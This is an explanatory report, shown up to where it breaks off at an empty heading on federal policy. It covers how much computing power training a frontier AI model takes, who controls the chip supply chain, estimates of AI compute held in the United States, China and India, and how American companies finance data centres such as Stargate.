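# Access to computing power for frontier AI in China, the United States and India

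## What does training a frontier model require, and who controls each part?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It comes from AI chips, which are processors designed for AI calculations. A large data centre holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Training a frontier model, a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, uses many of these chips for weeks or months. The chips are scarce and expensive, and they draw a lot of electricity.

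The United States, China and India obtain computing power for frontier AI in different ways. American developers rely on private capital. In China the state directs much of the effort, while US rules restrict which chips Chinese firms may buy. India's government subsidises a shared pool of chips, and foreign companies are also building large data centres there. Differences in money, chip supply or government competence might each explain why developers in some countries can train large models and those in others cannot. Judging between these explanations requires knowing what a training run consists of and who sells the parts.

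### Training and inference

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns input text into output. Training sets these parameters, starting with a stage called pretraining. A program feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, each a short word or part of one. It compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this for trillions of tokens over a full run. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan 2026), distinguishes pretraining from a second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches the raw model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant.

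Inference means running a trained model, for instance to answer a user's question. An operator can spread millions of requests over many separate sites, because one user's answer does not depend on another's. Training is harder to divide, because each chip works on part of the data or part of the model, and the chips must exchange results after every small step before starting the next. One slow connection therefore holds up thousands of chips, so developers prefer to put them on a single site with very fast links.

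A developer short of chips could run the ones it has for longer, but chips and training methods improve so quickly that a run started later, on better hardware, can overtake one started too early. Runs of more than a year are therefore unlikely, according to *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development. A developer can also join several sites together, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI for GPT-4.5, but this is harder to engineer and still requires enough chips. An Epoch AI estimate cited in IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* attributes about 40 percent of past growth in training compute to the use of more chips, 33 percent to longer runs and 27 percent to better chips.

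### The arithmetic of a training run

The size of a run is a count of single arithmetic steps. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one addition or one multiplication. For a language model a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is roughly the number of operations that training takes per parameter per token. Two of them make the prediction, as the chips multiply each parameter by a number and add the result to a running sum. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many current models use only some of their parameters on any given token, and for these the rule includes only the active ones. A model with 500 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens needs 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13), or about 10^26 FLOP. The rule works best for pretraining, because during reinforcement learning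 the model also generates long trial answers, and a count of training tokens doesn't include that work.

A second formula turns FLOP into time:

time = FLOP ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation)

A chip's peak speed is the figure on its specification sheet. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed a training run achieves, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The usual yardstick is the H100, a chip Nvidia launched in 2022. Its peak is 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and about 989 trillion on the more precise 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses the 8-bit figure to convert other chips into "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s with the same peak speed.

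At 40 percent utilisation, one H100 performs about 396 trillion useful operations a second. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 70 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip used for one hour). The table applies this figure to three clusters, using the H100's launch price of $34,000 and a power draw of about 1,000 watts per chip, both from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

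| H100s in the cluster | Days for 10^26 FLOP | Price of the chips alone | Power for the chips alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 731 | $136 million | 4 megawatts |
| 40,000 | 73 | $1.4 billion | 40 megawatts |
| 400,000 | 7.3 | $13.6 billion | 400 megawatts |

The run takes two years with 4,000 chips, and the model is obsolete by then. With 40,000 chips it takes ten weeks. The figure for 400,000 chips is a best case, because 40 percent utilisation is harder to sustain on a larger cluster. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would roughly halve all these times, if the developer can make it work.

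Renting 70 million GPU-hours costs the same whether 4,000 chips supply them or 400,000, but the hourly price varies widely. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, reported in *The Great GPU Shortage* that one-year contracts for H100s cost $2.35 an hour in March 2026, up from $1.70 the previous October. At $2.35, the run would cost about $165 million. Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, a vendor's survey last updated in November, cites a market median near $3.39 for chips rented on demand, which would bring the cost to about $240 million. Amazon's list price for reserved blocks, $5.97 according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), would bring it to about $420 million. Even at these prices, a buyer might not find 40,000 linked chips to rent. SemiAnalysis reported that on-demand capacity for all types of chip had sold out early in 2026 and that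 customers were not giving up the capacity they held.

Actual frontier runs fall both above and below 10^26 FLOP. The largest that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A run that size is five times the worked example, so it would take 40,000 H100s a full year and cost about $825 million at the contract price. No published estimate for a model released in 2026 appears to exceed Grok 4's. This seems odd, because Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and on that trend the record should now be several times 10^27 FLOP.

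Developers have stopped publishing how much compute they use to train their models, so outsiders must estimate it. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Epoch AI multiplies the amount of hardware by the hours it ran, or calculates the number of operations from the model's design and training data. When it can do neither, it infers compute from test scores. These estimates can be wrong by as much as a factor of 30, and almost no leading model of the past year has even a rough one, as Ritchie (2026) notes in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*.

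In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some at the frontier, used no more than 10^26 FLOP, counting reinforcement learning. The pseudonymous forum writer backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, took this as bad news for any treaty that relies on monitoring large clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the biggest Claude models to have used more. As an outsider, he guessed about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP for a run that Anthropic has put off until January 2027. The disclosure makes 10^26 FLOP a fair estimate of what a developer needs for a model near the frontier in 2026, but a low one for the largest models.

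The final run is also a small part of a developer's spending on compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) estimates that Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing power and related infrastructure between July and September 2026. The $165 million run in the worked example would be less than 2 percent of that. Much of the rest goes to serving customers. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A country that secured 70 million GPU-hours for one final run would therefore still need compute for the experiments that precede it.

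### Who makes the parts

American companies design most AI chips. Nvidia accounted for over 66 percent of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Google, Amazon and AMD also design AI chips, and Google's TPUs are gaining ground. Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal in computing power to about 2 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The main designer outside the United States is China's Huawei, whose Ascend chips made up roughly 6 percent of AI chip units in 2025. Ascend chips come from a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restrict Huawei's access to the usual one.

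Almost none of these designers own a chip factory. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly every leading AI chip, including those designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. It has begun production in Arizona, but most of its plants are still in Taiwan. Chip factories depend on machines that few companies can build, above all extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print features smaller than a virus on silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines, and TSMC is its most important buyer.

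High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor, supplies data quickly enough for a processor this fast. It is the most expensive component of the finished product, and SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make almost all of it. Epoch AI judged that HBM was perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025. The memory then goes to TSMC for packaging, which joins it to the processor on a single base. TSMC calls its process CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* treats packaging as a possible bottleneck, alongside memory and the most advanced silicon wafers. A shortage of any one of the three limits how many chips can be finished.

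Epoch AI estimates that the parts for chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon cost roughly $53 billion in 2025. That figure excludes everything around the chips, including ordinary processors, network switches, storage, cooling, power delivery, the building and the land. Taiwanese contract manufacturers, chiefly Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, assemble most of the servers that hold the chips. American brands such as Dell and Supermicro sell many of these servers.

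The largest buyers of servers are the hyperscalers, companies that run data centres on the largest scale. Five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Most of it is in the United States, which has received 72 percent of the compute installed since 2022, compared with about 10 percent for China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Amazon's campus for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and a capital cost of $35 billion. If Anthropic used the whole campus for the worked example, the training run would take a little over four days.

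Chips and servers can be shipped in, but electricity has to come from close by, so the host country's own utilities, grid operators and permit offices have the most control over this last step. However, just three companies, GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan, build most of the world's large gas turbines, which developers buy when the grid cannot serve them soon enough. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries, including the United States and India but not China. Servers and chips cost about the same everywhere and make up most of the capital cost, so cheap land and labour give a country little advantage. Building quickly matters more, because a year's delay costs the model's American data centre about $550 million over its life,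 more than it would lose if the electricity price doubled. The exact figures depend on many assumptions about future revenue, as the paper acknowledges.

No country controls the whole chain. The United States is strongest at the two ends, chip design and data centres, and depends on Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands for the steps in between. It and several of those partners also apply export controls, which require a government licence before certain goods or technology may go to certain buyers or countries. These controls cover EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory as well as finished chips. China has to find replacements for several steps at once. India neither designs nor fabricates leading AI chips, so it buys or rents what others make.

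### Four ways to get compute

A developer can own its chips. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to parent companies that own enormous numbers of chips, though each laboratory must share them with its parent's other businesses. An owner decides what to run and when, but has to find the money years ahead and keep the chips in use afterwards.

The second way to get compute is to rent it from a cloud company, which even the largest developers do. OpenAI was probably the largest user of compute among frontier developers at the end of 2025, with the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, and Anthropic used about 1.2 million. Virtually all of this compute belongs to their cloud partners, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, according to Epoch AI. To rent it, the two developers needed enough revenue and investor support to back very large contracts. Cloud companies keep some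 power over the developers that rent from them, particularly when they also train rival models, as Google does. SpaceX also both develops models and rents out compute. It owns the data centres behind Grok and rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

Governments can also supply compute by running public machines, granting GPU-hours on private ones, or paying part of developers' rental costs. Officials then decide who gets how much, and they usually have many applicants to satisfy. To provide the 70 million GPU-hours in the worked example, a public pool would have to give a single developer about 8,000 H100s continuously for a year.

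The fourth way is to use chips in another country. A developer may build a data centre abroad or, more simply, rent one and use it over the internet, which is called remote access. This matters most to developers in countries that cannot buy the best chips. Export controls on goods apply when a chip is shipped, but remote access sends only data across the border, so a government that wants to restrict it needs a rule written for that purpose. The developer also depends on the host country's law and the cloud company's goodwill, either of which can change during a training run.

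### State capacity and industrial policy

Industrial policy is government action meant to change what an economy produces. Its tools include subsidies, government purchases, tariffs, cheap credit and regulation. Examples are a grant towards a chip factory and an order that state firms buy domestic chips.

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions by raising money, coordinating its agencies, building things and enforcing rules. Political scientists dispute how to measure it. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its AI Gigafactories, a plan to support large computing clusters across the European Union. A year later, Phillips-Robins and colleagues found, the Commission had yet to issue its formal call for proposals and nobody had begun construction. Europe had an industrial policy for compute but had not yet shown the capacity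 to carry it out. OpenAI, meanwhile, had powered up the first phase of a data centre at Abilene, Texas, within thirteen months. Abilene is weaker evidence about the American state, because private firms paid for it and built it, while the government mainly helped by granting permits quickly.

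## How much AI compute is in each country, and who owns it?

A published figure for a country's compute may cover the chips in the country, the chips its companies own or the chips its developers use. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle adds to the American total by all three measures, because it is on American soil, belongs to an American company and serves an American developer. Many data centres are harder to assign to one country. If Microsoft rented out chips in Mumbai to a developer from Singapore, the chips would be in India, but the owner would be American and the user Singaporean. A figure for India's compute would include them only if it counted chips by location. Epoch AI keeps separate databases of how much compute exists, who owns it, who uses it and where it is. Most serious estimates draw on these databases, so an error in them would affect many other published figures.

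### Where the chips are

Governments don't publish how many AI chips their countries hold. Epoch AI's location estimate, released in October 2026, relies mainly on customs records. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, whoever designed them, so a chip bound for a data centre anywhere else has to cross a border, where officials record the type, value and destination of the goods. Chips that China makes for itself don't appear in these records, so the estimate uses domestic production figures for them.

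The shares mentioned earlier, 72 percent of the compute added since 2022 for the United States and about 10 percent for China, come from this method. China's share includes the chips it makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share is rising, and reached 78 percent of the compute added in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Recent purchases strongly affect each country's share of the total because most of the world's AI compute is new. Total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, so roughly 70 percent of it is less than a year old at any moment. If growth continued at that rate and the United States kept taking 78 percent of new compute, its share of the total would rise from 72 to about 76 percent within a year.

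Customs data measure AI hardware imperfectly because the codes for computer hardware include some products unrelated to AI and omit others that AI data centres need. Servers may also stop in one country for assembly before moving to another, and the importing and exporting countries' records sometimes differ. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a mismatch that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. The shares are therefore central estimates, and differences of a percentage point or two mean little. Data on large clusters show a similar pattern: almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

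The American and Chinese shares leave about 18 percent for all other countries combined, including India. Epoch AI's headline results do not include a separate figure for India. India's monthly imports of AI-related hardware grew rapidly, from about $700 million to $1 billion in 2025 to more than $2 billion in April 2026, according to Basis Point Insight's *From Oil to AI*, which cautions that the customs codes are imprecise. These totals cannot be reliably converted into H100-equivalents or a share of the world's compute, because they include memory, networking equipment and ordinary servers as well as AI chips.

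The Indian government's subsidised pool has 38,000 GPUs. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If each chip in the Indian pool counted as one H100, the pool would be about 0.25% of that total. Private data centres in India hold more, but no good public total exists for them.

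### Who owns them

Epoch AI estimates ownership from sales instead of shipments. It calculates how many chips each designer has delivered, mostly from the designer's reported revenue, and divides them among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It assigns Google's TPUs to Google and Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon. Epoch AI (2026) credits every Huawei Ascend chip to Chinese customers because it has found no sign of significant sales abroad. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because Nvidia sells to many buyers and names few of them. Epoch AI runs its calculation many times with different assumptions about sales and market shares, then reports the median and a range that covers 90 percent of the results.

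Epoch AI estimates that the five American hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The true American share is higher, because the 71 percent leaves out smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, as well as xAI, which owned most of the chips it used. Indian companies are not counted separately and fall within the remaining 24 percent, along with those American firms and all other owners.

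The American figures for location and ownership, 72 and 71 percent, are close by coincidence. The location figure covers all chips in the United States, whoever owns them. The ownership figure covers only five companies' chips but includes those outside the country, where American hyperscalers commonly build. The figures also have different dates. Epoch AI's ownership data stop at the end of 2025 and count a chip once its designer books the revenue, which can be months before anyone switches it on.

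China's figures are further apart, at about 10 percent by location and just over 5 percent by ownership. Smuggling probably explains part of the difference, because the ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips, which appear in sales records under another buyer's name, if at all. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute there. Including them would raise China's ownership share to about 8 percent. The smuggling estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million, which would put China's share between about 6 and 11 percent.

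Ownership is also a poor guide to who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented compute to the cloud company, not the tenant, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which rented almost everything they used in 2025, are counted as owning very little. If a Chinese developer rents chips in Malaysia from an American cloud company, those chips count toward the American total.

### Who uses them

Of these measures, use bears most directly on who can train a large model, but it has the poorest data. Epoch AI estimates it for only five leading developers. The two largest users among the independent ones, OpenAI and Anthropic, together had about 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than a fifth of the 15 million or more that existed worldwide at about the same time.

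Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers. Meta and Google use much of theirs to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and cloud companies rent chips to thousands of ordinary businesses. The leading developers can therefore increase their compute faster than the world's supply of chips grows, by taking a larger share of it. Within a few years, they may hold so much of the total that their compute can grow only as fast as chip production does.

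Several recent estimates give only the ratio of American to Chinese computing power. *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, a 2026 paper from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projects a ratio of about 10 to 1 between the five leading developers in each country, and about 8 to 1 for all use in the two countries. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang puts American capacity at roughly seven times China's, and Epoch AI's shares by location imply the same ratio. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, uses 9 to 1.

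These national ratios are close enough that differences in date and definition could explain the variation. But Parrack also estimates that one leading American developer has only about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which seems inconsistent with the 10 to 1 ratio for the top five. Both estimates could be right if compute is more concentrated among the Chinese developers. If the five American developers had equal amounts and Parrack's pair were the largest in each country, the largest Chinese developer would need about 57 percent of the compute held by the Chinese five. It would need an even larger share if the American compute were unequally divided. It is also possible that one of the estimates is wrong.

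A training run is done by one company, or at most a few working together, so the compute gap between individual developers matters more for training than the gap between countries. The national gap matters more for inference, because all of a country's chips can be used to handle separate requests. It would also matter for training if a government could make its companies pool their chips. Parrack considers the possibility that China could do this while the United States could not.

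The table shows the three measures. A dash means no good figure exists. The ranges for Chinese ownership reflect only the uncertainty about smuggling, so the full uncertainty is greater.

| Measure | United States | China | India | US-to-China ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in the country, share of world total added since 2022 | 72% (78% in the first half of 2026) | about 10% | – | about 7 |
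| Compute its companies own, share of world total at end of 2025 | at least 71% | just over 5%; 6–11% with smuggled chips | – | about 14; 6–11 with smuggled chips |
| Compute its developers use | 2.9 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI and Anthropic alone, end of 2025 | – | – | 8 for all national use; 10 for the top five developers; 3.5 for one leading pair |

India's column is empty because the available numbers measure things like the size of one public pool of compute or the value of a category of imports, not the country's total AI compute. Some published rankings still give India a precise figure.

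### Why national rankings disagree

Figures for each country's AI compute can be far wrong. For example, a ranking on Voronoi, a website for charts and infographics, puts the United States first, with 39.6 million H100-equivalents, and the United Arab Emirates second, with more than 23 million. Saudi Arabia and South Korea follow. India is sixth with 1.2 million, and China is lower still with 400,000.

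The ranking also lists the number of chips in each country, so its compute totals can be checked. It credits the Emirates with 23 million H100-equivalents from about 188,000 chips, which would require the average chip to match more than 120 H100s. In South Korea, the average chip would have to match about 250. Google's TPUv7, a recent chip, matches about 2.3. Even in the United States, the average chip would have to match seven H100s, making it three times as fast as a TPUv7.

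The ranking also implies an impossible world total. It gives the United States nearly half of the world's compute, which would put the total at about 80 million H100-equivalents, more than five times what existed in January 2026. In July 2026, the data centres on Epoch AI's list of the largest had about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 percent of deployed compute, according to Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*. That implies about 44 million worldwide, still well below 80 million.

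The most likely explanation is that the ranking adds planned data centres to existing ones. An announcement for a large campus usually gives its eventual capacity, which a compiler can convert into H100-equivalents years before anyone buys the chips. That would move countries with ambitious plans but few chips, such as the Emirates, to the top. The ranking gives India almost half a million chips, each equivalent to about 2.4 H100s. That performance is possible if nearly all of them are recent models, but the public pool contains only about a thirteenth as many chips. The ranking's figure of 400,000 for China is far too low. Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips alone is higher, and its figures imply a Chinese total of about 2 million at the end of 2025. On any reasonable count, China has far more compute than India or the Emirates.

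A planned total is a forecast at best, because projects slip and some never happen, so careful compilers separate planned sites from existing ones. A February note from the Federal Reserve (2026), which also uses Epoch AI's data, charts planned clusters separately and adds smaller projects without a completion date to its total for 2030. Chip counts based on announced megawatts can also be too high. A data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networking and cooling also need electricity, so dividing a site's full capacity by the rating of one chip gives about twice as many chips as the site can run.

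Counting chips without regard to their speed causes a different error, which is to overstate China's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of the compute, as 何 reported, because export controls and reliance on weaker chip models lower the average speed of its chips. These figures imply that the average AI chip in China has about half the peak speed of the average chip elsewhere, and that a chip count would make China's share of compute look almost twice as large as it is.

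Chinese officials usually report national computing power in exaflops, each a billion billion operations per second. Such a total means little without the number format. For example, 1,000 exaflops equals about 1 million H100s at 16-bit precision, but only about 500,000 at 8-bit precision, where an H100 runs twice as fast. Some totals use 32-bit numbers, which AI chips process much more slowly than 16-bit ones, so a ranking that mixes formats can be wrong by far more than a factor of two.

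Secrecy makes these problems worse for China than for the United States. American companies tell investors what they are building, and local permits and press coverage reveal much of the rest. The Federal Reserve treats its figures for existing Chinese clusters as a lower bound because they cover only verified systems, and it leaves China out of its chart of planned clusters because too little is known. Epoch AI's July 2026 list of more than 60 large data centres includes only three Chinese sites, which partly reflects what outsiders can find. The list covers about a quarter of the world's compute, so it cannot give a national share for any country. Estimates based on customs and sales records avoid the problem of finding the buildings.

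Even a sound estimate in H100-equivalents compares only peak arithmetic speed. It ignores how quickly a chip can read its memory or exchange data with its neighbours, which matters a great deal when a model is serving users. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes a newer index that accounts for memory and the links between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. China's share of the world's inference capacity could therefore be quite different from its 10 percent share of peak speed.

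## How do American developers pay for compute, and what does the US government add?

American technology companies own so much AI compute partly because they already had large profits before the AI boom. Google and Meta earn most of their profits from advertising, Microsoft from software and cloud services, and Amazon from cloud services and retail. All four now put much of that money into capital spending, which means buying things that last for years, such as buildings and servers. The table gives their latest figures, from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) and, for Microsoft's quarter, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

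| Company | Capital spending, July to September 2026 | Forecast for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | $720–740 billion |

The quarterly total was 84 percent higher than a year earlier. It includes money spent abroad and money spent on things unrelated to AI. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for only $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion. The total excludes Oracle, the fifth large hyperscaler.

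### Borrowing and promising

This spending has nearly used up the companies' free cash flow, the money a business generates that is left after capital spending. The four companies' combined total fell 70 percent in a year, to about $62 billion over the twelve months to September, and Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the latest quarter. Shareholders have begun to object. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, fell almost 13 percent on the day after its October results, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled.

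The companies therefore borrow. The Bank of England, Britain's central bank, expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is over twice as much as in 2025, and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

They also sign contracts that commit them to pay later. At the end of September, Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, more than four times its capital spending for the year. Most of this is recent. Google, Meta and Microsoft added nearly $900 billion of AI-related commitments between April and June, according to *美股财报季后的思考* (2026), an article by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. Some of these contracts are for chips and will become capital spending, but others are for rent and electricity and will not.

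A company can get a data centre without borrowing the full price, as Meta is doing in Louisiana and Texas. Meta is to invest 20 percent of the expected $41 billion cost, with outside investors supplying the other $33 billion. Meta will rent the buildings, starting in 2028 in Texas and 2029 in Louisiana. The $33 billion doesn't appear as Meta's debt, but the investors are willing to lend it because Meta has promised to pay rent.

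### Developers without a rich parent

OpenAI and Anthropic cannot draw on a parent company's profits, so they must pay for their long rental contracts with revenue and investors' money. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times what it spent in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of another. It could commit to this because its annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months.

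A long contract also helps the cloud company raise money. CoreWeave, a specialist cloud firm, borrowed $2.3 billion in 2023 using its Nvidia H100 chips as collateral. In loans of this type, a separate company holds the chips and the customer's contract, and the customer's payments go first to the lenders. If the payments stop, the lenders can take the chips. But used chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, so the lenders rely mainly on the customer's ability to keep paying.

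Chipmakers also put money into their customers. Nvidia owns shares in CoreWeave and sells it chips, and in September 2025 it agreed to buy any computing time CoreWeave could not sell, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. AMD promised OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, as OpenAI installs AMD chips. Both deals help the buyer pay, and critics call this circular financing because money a chipmaker puts into a customer can come back to it as sales, making demand look stronger than it would be if buyers used their own money.

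Suppliers in many industries lend to their customers, and this does no harm if the customers earn enough to pay. There is evidence that they might, since Microsoft's finance chief said in October that demand still exceeded supply, and rental prices for H100s had risen earlier in the year. But much of that demand comes from AI developers that are spending investors' money, so a full data centre doesn't prove that the final customers will cover its cost.

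The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank worries that trouble at one company could spread. If investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue, a developer might fail to pay its cloud company. The cloud company might then struggle to repay its lenders and might cancel orders with a chipmaker that owned shares in both companies. The Bank puts hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. It also found that recent falls in share prices had done little damage in other markets. A year earlier, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) had described a simpler arrangement, in which hyperscalers would pay for about half of AI infrastructure from their own cash flow, with outside financing, mostly debt, covering the rest.

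### Stargate, from announcement to operation

In January 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank announced Stargate at the White House, describing it as a $500 billion programme of data centres for OpenAI. Its first site, at Abilene in Texas, was already under construction. A company called Crusoe builds the campus, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI rents them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* tracks the campus's growth using satellite images, permits and company statements.

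| Date | Buildings in operation | H100-equivalents | Capital cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | none (land clearing begins) | 0 | – |
| September 2025 | 1 | 127,000 | $3.9 billion |
| December 2025 | 2 | 255,000 | $7.8 billion |
| May 2026 | 4 | 509,000 | $15.6 billion |
| September 2026 | 6 | 764,000 | $23.4 billion |
| November 2026 (estimate) | 8 | 1,019,000 | $31.2 billion |

The first racks of chips arrived in June 2025, and the first building was fully operational three months later. Oracle confirmed the six buildings in September 2026. The last row is less certain because Epoch AI assumed that the final two buildings would take as long to fit out as an earlier one had. *Oracle Says Its OpenAI Infrastructure Deal Is Fully Funded* (Faisal, 2026) still described the campus as "nearly complete" on 21 November. In the best case, the campus with all eight buildings would need about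 three days for the 10^26 FLOP training run described earlier.

Oracle is smaller than the other hyperscalers and has found it harder to raise money. Its shares had fallen for weeks as investors asked how it would pay for its OpenAI contract. In November it raised about $10 billion by selling shares and another $10 billion by borrowing. It then announced that the contract was fully funded and that any media claims to the contrary were wrong, according to Dina's *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (2026). The plan also relies on vendor financing, in which suppliers provide credit to their customer. Oracle said this was in place too, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). The main risk remains that Oracle must repay its lenders even if OpenAI can't pay Oracle.

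Abilene's $31 billion is about 6 percent of the $500 billion the partners announced. In September 2025 they named five more sites, bringing planned capacity to 7 gigawatts and planned investment to over $400 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025). By April 2026 they had seven American sites with more than 9 gigawatts planned. That is enough power for about 20 million H100-equivalents, as many as chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found construction or land clearing at all seven sites, but only Abilene was operating.

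Most of the others are due in late 2028. In Shackelford County, also in Texas, construction was well advanced by October 2026, but the developer's power supplier had a permit for less than half the electricity the campus needs. Thomas (2026) reported in the newsletter of Cleanview, which tracks data centre projects, that Texas approved a much larger gas plant on 19 November, after a two-month pause in such permits. The state's governor-elect has said she would pause data centre permits again.

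Stargate's plans have also changed. OpenAI gave up an expansion at Abilene, and Microsoft took the neighbouring site instead. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from a SoftBank subsidiary, with more capacity than the seven earlier sites combined (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). A month later OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for sites of only 20 to 30 megawatts to use while the giant sites were delayed (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*). Stargate has delivered one of the world's largest computing clusters in under two years, but most of the programme is still only planned.

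### How much the leading developers use

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 10 and 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The range comes mostly from uncertainty about the world total, since OpenAI disclosed its own power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts. Some of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then had not yet been installed. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and OpenAI's 1.7 million made up 11 percent; if it takes six, about 12 million were running and OpenAI's share was 14 percent.

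OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20 to 30 percent of the world's compute. Google and Meta own about a third of it, and their frontier laboratories may use roughly half of that third, though this is little more than a guess. All five developers together therefore probably used less than half of the world's compute.

The share could rise quickly. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with a combined 20 percent of the world's compute and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 40 percent after two and a half years and over 80 percent after five. Before reaching that level, they would have to pay for much of the growth in chip production themselves, and the borrowing described above would have to grow as they did.

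### Federal industrial policy

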